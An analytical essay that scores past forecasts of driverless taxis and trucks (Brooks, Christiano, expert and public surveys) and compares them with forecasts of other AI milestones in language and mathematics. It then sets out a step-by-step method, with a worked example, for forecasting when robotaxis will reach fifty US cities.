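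By this rule, Brooks loses about 0.12 points for his ten-city prediction if Waymo's areas count. He would have lost 0.8 points if he had predicted 2018 and 12.5 if he had predicted 2040. If Waymo's present service counts against his 2032 prediction, he loses at least 6.3 points for that prediction. He has lost up to 0.6 points so far for his prediction about the freeway lane, and the penalty will grow each year until someone builds such a lane.

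Brooks made one prediction about driverless cars that could prove too optimistic: that a major city would reserve a large area for them by 2031. He now admits that this is "in grave danger". He thinks his predictions overall have held up well but were a little too optimistic, which counting the correct ones would not show.

### Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano gave a probability as well as a date, so his forecast is easier to score. He had spent 10 to 20 hours reading about the field and an hour or two on the forecast. He offered even odds on ten cities by July 2023, mainly to test the general idea that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from what a technology can't yet do. His probability fell from 60% in April 2016 to 50–60% in mid-2017, and was below 50% by 2018.

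The table compares his forecast with 35%, the middle of the range he later thought reasonable, and with a sceptical 10%.

| Probability of ten cities by July 2023 | Brier score | Score if it had happened | Implied chance of first reaching ten in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 3.5% |
| 35% | 0.12 | 0.42 | 3.2% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.3% |

The Brier score clearly favours the sceptic, but it doesn't account for how late the event was. The last column does, by assuming that each forecaster thought the event equally likely in every year until it happened, at a rate that matches their stated probability. The sceptic's 10% implies an expected wait of almost half a century, so an arrival in 2026 is more surprising for the sceptic than for Christiano. By this measure, Christiano's forecast was almost three times as good as the sceptic's and about as good as a forecast of 35%.

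The assumption is crude, since nobody could have launched in ten cities in 2016. A sceptic who expected slow progress until 2023 and rapid expansion afterwards would do much better in the last column. Still, reaching ten cities took about ten years instead of seven, so Christiano's error was smaller than one might assume from his losing the bet.

One event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to events that happen 35% of the time, it takes about 15 independent cases before the expected result is two standard errors away from 60%. Christiano's dozen bets would be almost enough if they hadn't all been about much the same event.

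### His second forecast

In July 2023, just after losing the bet, Christiano estimated that it would take another two and a half years (his median) before the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest US cities. That put the date at about January 2026. Waymo announced its tenth metropolitan area on 24 February 2026.

The ten areas were Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. They include ten cities large enough for his terms, whether size is measured by the city itself or its metropolitan area. Orlando qualifies only by metropolitan area, but the Bay Area service also covers San Jose, which is one of the fifty largest cities.

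Access is a bigger problem. In the four newest areas, Waymo at first invited only some of the tens of thousands of people who had downloaded its app. Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities* (2026) reported that the company would open the service to everyone later in the year. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book through Uber and can't be sure of getting a Waymo.

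Waiting lists were a fairly mild restriction by the summer. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that nearly 150,000 people from the Dallas interest list had ridden before the service opened to everyone there in August. Waymo opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to everyone on 14 October. At least ten large cities then had a service without a waiting list, not counting Miami, Houston and Orlando. Tampa is close to the cut-off for the fifty largest cities.

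Christiano's median was about one month early if invitations count and at most nine months early if they don't. This is a very good result, though partly luck. He had raised the estimate from two years to two and a half within a minute of posting it, and told readers to take the change as a sign of how unstable the estimate was. He also said he would accept even odds on ten cities by July 2028, and he would already have won that bet.

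Some of his original bets had a harder condition, that the service could handle more than half of each city's commutes after allowing for bad weather and the limits of the service area. His median for ten such cities was three and a half years, or about January 2027. Waymo will probably miss that date. Its first zones in Texas covered 25 to 60 square miles each, while Houston covers about 640. Lambert reports large expansions in October, but none were in Texas.

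### Surveys of experts and the public

*Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems* (Underwood, 2014) surveyed a panel of 20 specialists on when various systems would reach the market. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see an anonymous summary of the group's answers before each new round. After three rounds, Underwood put the questions to people attending a symposium on automated vehicles in San Francisco, and 217 of about 560 responded. Only some of the respondents described themselves as experts.

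The table gives the median answers, with the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| System | Panel | Symposium | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed shuttle in pedestrian areas | 2016 (2015–2017) | 2018 (2016–2020) | Mostly trials with staff on board |
| Freeway driving, with the driver as backup | 2018 (2017–2019) | 2019 (2018–2020) | Honda, March 2021, in slow traffic only |
| Freeway driving that needs no backup | 2019 (2018–2022) | 2020 (2018–2024) | Waymo taxis, late 2025; no private car |
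| Trucks driving in close convoys | 2020 (2019–2022) | 2020 (2019–2024) | Not in general use |
| Level 4 on freeways and ordinary streets | 2025 (2024–2028) | 2025 (2024–2030) | Waymo taxis, late 2025; no private car |
| Full automation | 2030 (2025–2035) | 2030 (2027–2035) | Not met |

Respondents were too optimistic about the systems they expected first. Waymo offered driverless rides in cities five years before it offered them on freeways, where a car in trouble can't simply stop, but respondents had expected freeways to be much easier than city streets. The experts agreed closely about freeway driving, with half of the answers within two years of one another for the version with a backup driver, but their typical answer was still about three years too early.

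The longer forecasts look more accurate, but the questions were less clear. Underwood describes the Level 4 system in one place as limited to certain areas, which fits Waymo. In another, he describes it as covering whole trips on urban and rural roads with a person in the driver's seat, and no such car exists. He gives a robotic taxi as an example of full automation, and by that standard the 2030 forecast was ten years too late. If full automation means driving on every road a person could, it hasn't arrived.

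The symposium's answers also only weakly confirm the panel's, because Underwood showed respondents the panel's results before they answered, which may have influenced them. The panel members had influenced one another too. Across all the systems, the number of "never" answers fell from nine in the first round to one in the last. Underwood took this as a sign of growing confidence, but it could also show members moving towards the group's view.

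Summaries of the results left out almost all of this detail. WardsAuto quotes Underwood telling an audience, "2020 is the date for introduction of all these systems." But his own figures were 2025 for Level 4 on ordinary streets and 2030 for full automation.

In a later poll, industry executives were more cautious than their companies had been in their announcements. Organisers of a conference in California asked 300 people from the car, energy and technology industries when Americans would be able to buy a Level 5 car. Nearly 75% said not before 2030, according to Greentech Media's *Not So Fast. Fully Autonomous Vehicles Are More Than a Decade Away*. They are probably right, since no such car is close to going on sale.

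The public was more optimistic than Underwood's panel. *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* reports 15 online surveys of 18,970 people in 128 countries between 2014 and 2019. The median respondent expected most cars in their own country to be able to drive fully automatically by 2030. Underwood's panel expected the first fully automated vehicle to go on sale that year, and replacing most of the cars on the road would take at least another decade. The public's forecast will almost certainly be wrong. The share of respondents who expected most cars to be automated by 2020 did fall in the later surveys.

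### Why the promises were bolder than the experts

Executives had good reasons to announce early dates. Ford's 2016 press release also announced a $75 million investment in a sensor company and a plan to double its Silicon Valley staff. A target of 2021 would attract engineers and partners more easily than "some time in the 2030s". Tesla also had to persuade customers. Brooks writes that many of them paid in advance for self-driving software because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis.

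An announced date is also often a target that a company might meet only if everything goes well. If each of the eighteen promises in Brooks's table had a 10% chance of being met, and they were independent, all of them would fail about 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸). At 50% each, all eighteen would fail about once in 260,000 times. The result is consistent with executives announcing dates they privately thought unlikely, but they may instead have been badly mistaken.

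Heavy investment doesn't show that investors expected quick success either. Rinehart cites an estimate that companies had spent at least $160 billion on automated vehicles by late 2022. If success would make a company worth $200 billion, a 10% chance of success is worth $20 billion, so investors can put in billions even if they think they will probably lose the money.

Christiano claims that most insiders were not over-optimistic, but his evidence is thin because he spoke to only three people who worked on self-driving cars. The people who accepted his bets were also bound to be sceptics, since nobody who thought self-driving cars were likely to reach ten cities would have bet against it at even odds.

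Underwood's panel provides better evidence. At least three quarters of its members expected Level 4 driving on ordinary streets to reach the market in 2024 or later. Most of them would presumably have thought that a taxi service in ten cities by July 2023 was unlikely, and Christiano says the people he spoke to thought so too.

There is also evidence against him. Holman of General Motors said in 2016 that most of the industry expected self-driving cars by 2020 or sooner, though he may have been repeating what companies said in public. Urmson knew the technology as well as anyone and still expected tens of thousands of self-driving cars by 2024. Underwood's specialists, who came mainly from the car industry, predicted freeway driving several years too early.

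Christiano's claim therefore seems right about driverless taxis in many cities, but too generous to insiders' forecasts in general. The specialists were more cautious than the executives, but they misjudged which kinds of driving would be easy to automate.

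## Whether other AI milestones were easier to predict

Forecasters have made errors as large about other AI milestones as about driving, but often in the opposite direction. Several achievements in language and mathematics came years or even decades sooner than expected, while machines have taken longer than expected to do physical jobs. Some of the best evidence comes from surveys that asked the same researchers about many milestones, so the differences between the predicted dates don't simply reflect different forecasters.

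### What researchers expected in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about when AI would be able to do 32 tasks and four occupations. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Each task went to a random subset of at least 24 respondents. Each forecast date is the year in which the respondents' average probability reached 50%.

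| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Met, probably in 2023 |
| Write a school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Met, probably in 2023 |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Driverless trucks on some routes; nobody has automated the whole job |
| Do a retail salesperson's job | 2031 | Not met |
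| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | No well-known case |

Machine translation had an established research programme in 2016, with working products, shared test sets and several large companies competing. The forecast for it was very accurate. Language models like OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed the test in the question in 2023, although nobody ran exactly that test, which covered most kinds of text and included difficult languages such as Czech and Arabic.

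Essay writing had no comparable programme, and it arrived at about the same time. GPT-4 got the top grade on the American advanced-placement exam in US history, which includes essays. The question also required the essay to get past plagiarism detectors. These check for copied text, so they are little obstacle to a program that writes new sentences. The question didn't mention software that tries to detect AI writing.

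The question about retail work is harder to answer because it covers a whole job. A chatbot can advise a customer and take an order, but a shop assistant also restocks shelves, finds the right size and deals with thieves. Respondents disagreed widely, with those who had studied in Asia expecting automation by 2026 and those who had studied in North America by 2036.

Whether a novel becomes a bestseller depends on publishers and readers as well as the writing. A model may already be able to write a bestseller, but this would be hard to know until somebody published the book, and the publisher might prefer not to say that a model wrote it.

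### Driverless trucks

Aurora, which Chris Urmson co-founded after leaving Google, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. In July 2026 it introduced a second generation of driverless trucks. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's production partner, Roush, aimed to build them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026.

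The service is still tiny. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts Aurora's total at 440,000 autonomous miles by June. Even if the trucks had a perfect record, Kalra and Paddock's method would require about nine times that distance to show that they match human drivers on injuries, and more than 500 times that distance to show it for deaths.

Aurora had revenue of $2 million and a net loss of $270 million in the second quarter, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese report on its results. The company planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, earning about $80 million a year in total, or $400,000 each. At Aurora's target price of just over $2 a mile, each truck would have to drive almost 200,000 miles a year, or about 550 miles a day. This is roughly twice what one human driver covers, since American rules limit a driver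 to 11 hours at the wheel in a shift, so the plan depends on keeping the trucks busy day and night.

Aurora wants carriers to run the trucks themselves from 2027 and pay at least $0.85 a mile for the automated driver. American carriers spend very roughly a dollar a mile on a human long-haul driver's pay and benefits, so the automated driver could be slightly cheaper on routes it can handle. But Aurora has such large losses that its price isn't evidence that automated driving costs less to provide.

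Kodiak, a competitor, is a little further behind. In early September it said that its safety case, the structured argument that its trucks are safe enough to run alone, was 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Three weeks later, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported that Kodiak's trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston route without the safety observer taking control. Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. On 1 December, Fisher (2026), in *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*, still described the company as nearing its driverless highway debut. The last 7% of a safety case may take much longer than an average 7%, so the 93% figure is of little use for predicting a launch date.

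Texas has been the main market for autonomous trucks. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners also launched a service there. California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak, only in August 2026. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed.

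The survey's headline for the 2027 forecast was about "driving a truck", which machines already do on some motorways, but its question was about the occupation. About two million Americans drive heavy trucks for a living, and many drive in snow, reverse into cramped loading bays or deliver in cities. No company seems close to automating all of that more cheaply than human drivers can do it by the end of next year, so the forecast will probably prove too early.

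### How later surveys moved the dates

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers, mostly in late 2019, about many of the same tasks (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They asked when each task would be "achieved and made public", a stricter standard than feasibility but easier to check. The table gives dates from both surveys, calculated in the same way as in 2016.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | Outcome |
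|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | 2025 | Not met by 2022 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 2025 | Probably 2023 |
| Write a history essay | 2026 | 2026, for a college essay | Probably 2023 for the school essay |
| Drive better than the median human in a wide range of conditions | Not asked | 2027 | Not met outside limited areas |
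| Write a bestselling novel | 2049 | 2034 | No well-known case |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2031 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2041 | Close, or met, in 2026 |

The forecasts that changed most, for the Putnam competition and theorem proving, each moved nearly 20 years earlier. That was the right direction, but the new dates were still too late. By late 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam problems, compared with 90 for the best student.

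Smaller shifts in the forecasts may only reflect differences in method. Zhang and colleagues found that 13 of 18 milestones had moved closer since 2016, but they took the median shape of the respondents' probability curves, whereas the 2016 survey averaged the probabilities. With the 2016 method, their figures show only 7 of 18 moving closer. The forecast for assembling any LEGO set moved seven years closer by one method and two years further away by the other. The 2019 question also allowed specialised robot hardware, which the 2016 question had ruled out.

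Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and compared the results with a similar survey from 2022. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the predicted dates moved closer for 21 and further away for 11, with an average change of one year.

The change was much larger for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers expected such machines in 2061 when asked in 2016, and in 2060 when asked in 2022. In 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared, they said 2047. The forecast was a poor early warning of these systems because it moved 13 years closer only after the public had seen them.

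The wording of the questions had an even larger effect. In 2023, respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of such machines said in 17 years, on average. Answers from those asked for the probability by fixed years implied 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast date was 2116, almost 70 years later than the date for tasks, though the two events are nearly the same.

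The respondents also did better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. The 2016 answers implied that about four would be met by January 2022, with a 95% range of one to seven, and Zhang and colleagues counted two. One was beating top poker players, which happened in July 2019, slightly before the predicted date. The other was beating professional testers on every game in a standard set of Atari games, which DeepMind announced in March 2020. The 2016 respondents had predicted this for 2025 or 2033, depending on how their answers were averaged. Even the 2019 respondents, surveyed about six months before the announcement, did not expect it before 2023.

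In 2016, researchers expected a program to beat the best human players at Angry Birds by 2019, earlier than any other milestone on the list, but none had done so by January 2022. Zhang and colleagues note that most winners of the yearly competition came from university laboratories, which had less computing power than the large companies. Perhaps the task was feasible all along and nobody put in the effort it required.

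### Forecasts that were too slow

Computer Go was an established research field well before 2016, with competing teams, regular tournaments and ratings. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that beating a top professional would take another ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. It combined search with neural networks trained on human games and then by playing against itself, and it was far stronger than expected from the earlier trend.

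A trend also misled forecasters about MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned experienced forecasters to predict scores on MATH and three other benchmarks. The best models at the time solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than they expected.

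Only one of Steinhardt's four benchmarks improved more slowly than the forecasters had expected. It measured robustness, meaning whether an image classifier still gives the right answer after someone slightly alters the image to fool it. Of the four, this benchmark is the closest to what makes driving difficult.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made predictions and tried to persuade one another. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest competition for school students. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the AI experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems.

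The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' probability was nearly four times as high, which counts in their favour, but this is only one event.

Forecasts for research mathematics were even further off. In autumn 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026.

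*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Whether AI has met the survey's milestone for theorem proving is still somewhat debatable, because the milestone also required the AI to work autonomously and choose the theorems itself, and Alpöge guided Claude at the start of the Riemann proof.

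AI performance on paid office work has improved almost as quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

This score would have been difficult to extrapolate, because the first result was a single point with no earlier results to show a trend. The score has since doubled about every three months on average, but that can't continue, because it would pass 100% within another four or five months. The odds, or the ratio of successes to failures, are easier to extrapolate than the percentage. They rose 27-fold, from 1:39 to about 1:1.4, and another rise of the same size would take the score to about 95%. But the other leading models in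 Anthropic's comparison scored only about 21%, so extrapolating from those models would have led to a much lower forecast.

### What the errors have in common

The table sets these milestones beside driving. "Programme" means an established research programme aimed at the milestone itself when the forecast was made.

| Milestone and date of forecast | Programme | Usable trend | Needs very high reliability | Needs physical deployment | Error |
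|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten cities, 2016 | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Too early: 7 years expected, 10 taken |
| Truck driver's job, 2016 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Probably too early |
| Folding laundry, 2016 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Too early |
| Retail salesperson's job, 2016 | No | No | No | Yes | Open |
| Beating the chess champion, 1989 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Slightly too late |
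| Beating a top Go player, 2014 | Yes | Yes, until the method changed | No | No | Too late: 10 years expected, 2 taken |
| Translation, 2016 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Slightly too late |
| School essay, 2016 | No | No | No | No | Too late: 10 years expected, 7 taken |
| Bestselling novel, 2016 | No | No | No | No | Open |
| Half of the MATH problems, 2021 | Yes | Weak | No | No | Too late: 4 years expected, 1 taken |
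| Olympiad gold, 2022 | Partly | No | No | No | Too late: 8 to 13 years expected, 3 taken |
| Millennium Prize problem, 2023 | Partly | No | No | No | Too late: 27 years expected, 3 taken |
| Freelance projects, 2025 | Yes | No | Sometimes | No | No dated forecast to compare |

On this evidence, an established programme makes it more likely that a milestone will be reached at all, but doesn't reliably make the date easier to predict. In the rows marked "Yes", the errors are small for chess and translation, but Go took a fifth of the expected time and MATH a quarter. Essays had no programme of their own, yet that forecast was better than those for Go and MATH.

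Whether a task requires physical deployment is a better guide to whether its forecast was too early or too late. The forecasts for taxis and laundry were too early, and the one for trucks probably will be, while every scored forecast for a task that software can do alone was too late. The need for reliability can't fully explain this pattern, because mistakes in folding laundry harm nobody. Robots are also slow to build and test, whereas a company can run a mathematics model on thousands of problems overnight.

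This pattern comes from few cases, and some of them are well known only because the result was a surprise. Angry Birds doesn't fit the pattern, since it needs neither a robot nor great reliability and still took longer than expected. It does support the weaker claim that a task can remain unsolved indefinitely if no well-funded team wants to work on it.

Forecasters may also have missed relevant work by looking for a separate programme for each task. Companies were building general language models that turned out to write school essays, translate and solve competition problems, so essays didn't need their own programme. A forecaster who went through the 2016 list task by task would have found little work on essays and concluded that AI was far from writing them. Driving has benefited less from this kind of general progress so far, although some of its methods came from image recognition.

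### How accurate technology forecasts are in general

Three studies have checked technology forecasts after their target dates had passed. In 2002 Richard Albright reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. His panel judged that fewer than half had happened in time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

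In a 2013 study, Shannon Fye and colleagues compared a large set of forecasts from published documents with what happened, and tested nine features that might explain their accuracy. Only the time horizon and the forecasting method mattered. Forecasts for the near future were more accurate than distant ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than opinion. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, but quantitative methods were better for predicting when. Wrong forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though the reason wasn't clear from the data.

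In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high, even 20 to 30 years ahead. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about technologies meant to have physical effects, such as weapons.

The studies disagree about long forecasts partly because they define success differently. Kott and Perconti's sources described what armies would have by about 2020, and a description can be broadly right even if every date in it is wrong, whereas Kahn and Wiener's list named particular inventions. Two of the three studies support a distinction between information and physical technology, but they judged whether the technology arrived. Recent AI forecasts were mostly right about whether the technology would arrive but wrong about the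 date.

### The 95 timelines

Forecasts of human-level AI are less closely tied to any established programme than forecasts of the milestones above. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 such forecasts and concluded that experts' predictions contradicted one another and were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions" (quoted in AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, 2015).

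The comparison with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column saying who was an expert. It did have a column called "expert authority", which recorded how a prediction had been reached. That category excluded experts who gave a detailed argument and could include journalists who relied on an expert's opinion. It contained 62 predictions and left out 33, exactly the numbers the paper gave for experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed that the paper had probably used this column to separate the two groups.

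As a result, Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in the comparison at least once as an expert and at least once as a non-expert. Such repeats made up only a little over 10% of the data, but because of them the comparison could no longer show that experts had no special knowledge.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions into four groups.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
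|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts differ, but not necessarily because some groups know more. People who think general AI is near are more likely to choose to work on it. AI Impacts estimated that drawing on such optimistic groups makes the median forecast about two decades earlier. The data were also limited. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of a related collection of forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and people interviewed by one person.

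Muehlhauser also checked the sources of famous early predictions and found that later writers had often exaggerated the hype. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Herbert Simon did predict in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, which was 30 years too early. But in a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% correctly thought that adult human-level intelligence was more than 50 years away. People remember the field as more confident than it was because the optimists made better stories.

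### From driving to general AI

In 2019 Brooks argued that general AI was a long way off because an AI with all human abilities could drive a car, so it couldn't arrive before a car that drives as well as people do. Brooks took Urmson's "30 to 50 years" as the time self-driving would need. Experts interviewed for a recent book had put general AI at 2099 on average, and survey respondents had put it around 2050. Brooks, whose own guess was 2200 and later 2300, thought even the book's experts were "wildly optimistic".

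Brooks's first step is sound. If every general AI could drive anywhere, general AI can't be more likely by a given year than the software for a Level 5 car. Someone who gives Level 5 software a 20% chance by 2035 can't consistently give general AI 40%. But that person could resolve the contradiction either by lowering the estimate for general AI, as Brooks did, or by raising the estimate for driving.

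The date is the weak part of the argument because Urmson was describing how long driverless vehicles would take to spread, and the argument depends on when the software becomes capable. Limited services also show that the software is improving, even if they fall short of Level 5. In 2019 Brooks wrote that every experimental vehicle on public roads still had a safety driver or attendant on board, which is no longer true.

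Christiano disputes the assumption that driving is an easy early step. In *Self driving car bets*, he argues that it could be as hard as being a scientist or engineer, or harder. This is Moravec's paradox again, which he notes was well known before self-driving cars fell behind schedule, so he did not invent it to excuse the delay. If he is right, an AI could do most scientific work while cars still needed help, and slow progress in driving would be weak evidence about when that would happen.

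A reader of his essay added a practical reason. A car's computer has to react at once and run on the car's battery. Tesla's chip used about 36 watts, by the reader's estimate, and ten times as much computing would have cut the car's range by about 6%, while a hundred times as much would have cut it severely. A language model in a data centre doesn't have these limits, so companies could improve it by making it much larger.

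On the evidence of 2026, Christiano was right about mathematics. AI has solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and there is still no Level 5 car. He was less clearly right about science and engineering as a whole. Proofs are unusually easy to check, and much of science involves laboratory work, where robots face some of the same difficulties as self-driving cars. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index still fell short of professional work on more than half of the projects, even though none involved physical tasks.

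Brooks's bound still holds for an AI that can do everything people can, and no such system exists. But he also concluded that general AI was too distant to say anything sensible about its promises or threats. That doesn't follow, because an AI that can't drive may still change mathematics, office work or computer security. In 2023, Christiano gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert.

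The order of events could also be the reverse of what Brooks assumed. If AI systems become good enough at research to design better sensors, simulators and driving software, they may finally make a Level 5 car possible. The two milestones could then arrive close together, after a long period of seemingly slow progress in driving.

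## Judging a new milestone, with a worked forecast

A forecaster can judge a new milestone by checking the possible sources of error in order. The table lists the steps, and its last column gives the answers that should widen the range of dates.

| Step | Question | Widen the range if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the resolution criteria | What exactly must happen, and who decides? | Reasonable readings give dates more than a year apart |
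| 2. Ask what remains to be discovered | Can anyone list the remaining work? | Some of it needs an idea nobody has had |
| 3. Find a measure and its trend | What number is rising, and what level does the milestone need? | The record is short, or there is no agreed measure |
| 4. Set the reliability required | How many failures will users and regulators accept? | Nobody knows, or the answer is several nines away |
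| 5. List the deployment steps | Who must build, approve, fund and want it? | A step depends on a new law or a single funder |
| 6. Take an outside view | How long did similar projects take? | They took very different times, or people disagree about which are similar |
| 7. Combine the parts | What are the 10%, 50% and 90% dates? | The parts are likely to go wrong together |
| 8. Name what would change it | What could happen next year that would move the dates? | Nothing informative will happen for years |

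### Whether splitting a forecast helps

Splitting a question into parts has a mixed record. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong gave 280 people ten estimation problems. Some people estimated the answer directly, while others estimated several parts and multiplied them. Splitting improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme, unfamiliar number. On other problems it often made the estimates worse, probably because each part added its own error.

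A date a few years away isn't an extreme number in that sense, so splitting the forecast may not make it more accurate, but it makes disagreements easier to resolve. Two people who disagree about 2029 can find out whether they disagree about permits or about how fast the fleet will grow, and then look for evidence on that point.

Splitting a forecast into stages can mislead badly when the stages are correlated. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of 0.5⁶, or just under 2%. Trump won the nomination. Silver should have estimated the chance at each stage given that Trump had already passed the earlier ones, since a candidate who has done that is probably stronger than he first appeared.

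A forecast about taxis could go wrong in the same way. Suppose permits, cars, money, reliability, demand and public consent each have an 80% chance of being in place by a certain date. The chance that all six will be in place is 26% if they are independent, but 80% if they always succeed or fail together.

Ignoring the correlation between delays makes the range of dates too narrow. Suppose five steps follow one another and the length of each has a standard deviation of six months. The total length has a standard deviation of about 13 months if the delays are independent, but 30 months if a common cause delays every step by the same amount.

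### Defining the fifty-city milestone

The worked example is a forecast of when driverless taxis will be open to the public in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities. Brooks predicted in 2018 that this would not happen before 2028. Several of the inputs below are guesses, so the resulting dates only illustrate the method.

Even the current number of Waymo service areas is uncertain. On 1 September 2026, Herger counted 15 areas in *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver* (2026) and 13 in another post. Listing the areas by name gives 14, and Las Vegas became the fifteenth on 14 September.

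These are metropolitan areas, which can each include several cities. The Phoenix service alone covers parts of five of the hundred biggest cities: Phoenix, Mesa, Gilbert, Chandler and Scottsdale. Waymo serves at least part of 21 of the hundred. Tesla now runs driverless taxis in eight areas of Texas and Florida, but these add only Fort Worth, which brings the total to 22. Waymo still has waiting lists in Denver, Las Vegas and North Las Vegas, so 19 of the 22 are open to everyone.

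Most of these cities have only partial coverage. Chen (2026) reports in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* that the service began around the main strip, most of which is outside the city's legal limits. Waymo covers at most 8% of Houston. Houston, Dallas and San Antonio would all fail a rule requiring Waymo to cover half of each city.

For this example, the milestone is met on the first day when any adult can hail a taxi without joining a waiting list, and ride with nobody in the front seats, in 50 of the 100 most populous municipalities in the Census Bureau's 2025 estimates. The service must cover at least ten square miles of each city. Any number of companies may contribute, and remote staff may advise the cars. Excluding services with waiting lists makes the test strict, because Waymo had already carried hundreds of thousands of riders in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa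 before it opened to everyone there.

Reaching fifty cities seems to require little discovery. Heavy snow is still a hard problem, but enough of the hundred cities have mild winters for the total to reach fifty without the snowiest ones.

### The trend in cities

Waymo served ten metropolitan areas in February 2026. Growing to fifty takes 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5). If the number of areas doubles every 12, 18 or 24 months, Waymo will reach fifty in mid-2028, August 2029 or late 2030, respectively.

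The next table repeats the calculation from the counts in early December 2026.

| What is counted | Count now | Doublings left | Doubling in 12 months | In 18 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan areas, including waiting lists | 15 | 1.7 | August 2028 | July 2029 | May 2030 |
| Cities in the top 100, including waiting lists | 22 | 1.2 | February 2028 | September 2028 | April 2029 |
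| Cities in the top 100, open to everyone | 19 | 1.4 | April 2028 | January 2029 | September 2029 |

With an 18-month doubling time, counting areas instead of cities moves the date by ten months.

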